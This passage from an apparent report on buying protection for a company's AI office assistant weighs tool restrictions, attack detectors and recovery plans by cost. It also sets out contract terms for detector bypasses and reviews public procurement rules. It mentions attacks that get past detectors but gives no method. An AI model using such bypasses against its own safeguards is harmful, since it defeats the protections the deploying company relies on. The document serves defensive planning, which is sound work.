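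Anderson makes a related argument for keeping the security-critical part of a system small. He imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one flaw a year. The defenders test for 10 million hours a year. Anderson says they will find 100,000 flaws in the first year and have a 10 per cent chance of finding the attacker's, but his assumptions give 10,000 flaws and a 1 per cent chance. Either way, the attacker probably succeeds with one ten-thousandth of the defenders' effort. One solution Anderson suggests is to make the security-critical part small enough for the defenders to find all its flaws. Every tool or connection the company removes from the assistant helps shrink that part.

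Restrictions come before detectors because the company can check the assumptions behind a restriction, whereas attackers can adapt to a detector. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (Brauchler, 2025) makes the same point by describing guardrails as statistical measures, not security boundaries. Installing the restriction first also shows which attacks the detector still has to stop.

Recovery comes last because it deals with whatever the other measures let through. If both controls work and six attacks a year succeed, a recovery plan that halves the damage saves $150,000. If the restriction is misconfigured, 30 attacks succeed and the same plan saves $750,000. With an 8 per cent chance of misconfiguration, the plan is worth about $198,000 a year. The company should still set up basic logging at the start, because it can't estimate the number of attacks without it.

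This order doesn't work for some systems. Restricting a public chatbot's tools, for example, won't keep dangerous instructions out of its answers, so most of the budget has to go to detectors.

It also fails when a restriction would remove the reason for having the system. Suppose the assistant mainly answers customers, and blocking mail to outsiders would cost the company $4.5 million a year in lost business. The restriction saves only $4 million, so the company would be better off without it. The detector alone still has a net benefit of about $3.1 million.

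The type of harm can also change the order. If the worst an attacker can do is delete files, a daily backup may be cheaper than any detector and should come earlier. If a single successful attack would do disastrous, irreversible harm, recovery helps little, and the company may have to do without the system until a restriction can prevent such an attack.

### Terms to put in the contract

A good control can be a bad purchase if the vendor won't let the customer test it or is slow to fix it. The table gives example terms for the office assistant's detector. The vendor and customer would have to negotiate the deadlines.

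| Term | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Right to test and publish | The company, or a tester it chooses, may attack its own copy of the detector and publish the results 90 days after reporting them to the vendor |
| Notice of bypasses | The vendor tells the company within three days of confirming a bypass, even if another customer found it |
| Time to fix | The vendor repairs a confirmed bypass within 14 days and refunds the fee for every day after that |
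| Logs | The company can export a record of every verdict from the past year and read it without the vendor's software |
| Exit | The company may cancel and recover unused fees if the vendor misses a deadline or a test disproves a written claim |

The right to test needs to be explicit because ordinary licences may forbid it. In 2015, Davidson, Oracle's security chief, wrote a blog post telling customers and researchers to stop reverse engineering Oracle's software to find flaws, which she said broke their licence agreements. She added that Oracle would fix genuine flaws but wouldn't give the customer who reported one a special patch. Oracle soon removed the post and said it didn't reflect the company's beliefs (Hackett, 2015, *Oracle's security chief posted a crazy ranting tirade. Then Oracle deleted it*). Davidson's complaint that her staff wasted time on reports of flaws that didn't exist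 was reasonable. A contract can deal with this by requiring the tester to demonstrate a working bypass.

A vendor worried that a notice to thousands of customers will also inform attackers can leave out how the bypass works. The notice only has to tell customers which protection they have temporarily lost, so that they can, for instance, stop the assistant from opening attachments until the fix arrives.

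The company can use the purchase calculation to estimate what a quick repair is worth. After the restriction, the detector saves $700,000 a year, or about $1,900 a day. If a bypass makes it useless for 60 days, the company loses about $115,000, compared with $27,000 for 14 days. If publicity about the bypass attracts ten times as many attackers, the loss rises to about $19,000 a day. In 2002, Litchfield considered a couple of months quick for a repair to Oracle's database server, which ran on about sixty operating systems. A vendor that runs a classifier on its own servers has fewer versions to test, so the company can reasonably ask for a shorter deadline.

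The Evolv case shows why a buyer should negotiate a right to cancel. Evolv generally locked its customers into contracts of several years, and schools gained that right only through the settlement. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave them 60 days to use it and excluded any school that had first tried the scanners in a pilot programme of at least 30 days. A company should therefore use any pilot to attack the product as well as to see whether staff like it, because after a pilot the company may find it harder to argue that the advertising was misleading.

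### What public rules already provide

Some public rules cover part of this list. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued M-25-22, a memorandum on how federal agencies should buy AI. It tells agencies to seek contracts that let them regularly monitor a system's performance and risks and that protect them from being locked in to one supplier. It also asks them to require notice before a vendor adds new AI features. The lock-in protection matches the exit term, and the notice helps with retesting, because a new feature can open a new route for an attack.

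The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025, and ETSI, a European standards body, later based a specification on it. Under the code, developers should test the security of their systems before release, publish a policy for handling reported vulnerabilities, and supply security updates, and organisations that operate AI systems should keep logs. The code is voluntary, so a company that wants to rely on it should write the relevant parts into the contract. Neither the code nor the American memorandum sets a deadline in days for repairing a bypass.

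Rules for auditors could make independent tests more trustworthy. Anderson attributed the failures of the Common Criteria partly to the lack of any real penalty for incompetent or dishonest evaluators. AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol with the state and letting the public report their misconduct. A register could let buyers check for complaints before hiring an auditor, but it wouldn't show which auditors are skilled at finding bypasses.

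The FTC's proposed order against Workado also required the company to post a description of its evidence on its website within a day of making a claim about how well a detector works. A buyer can ask for the same disclosure in a contract and require the vendor to update it whenever a new test contradicts it.
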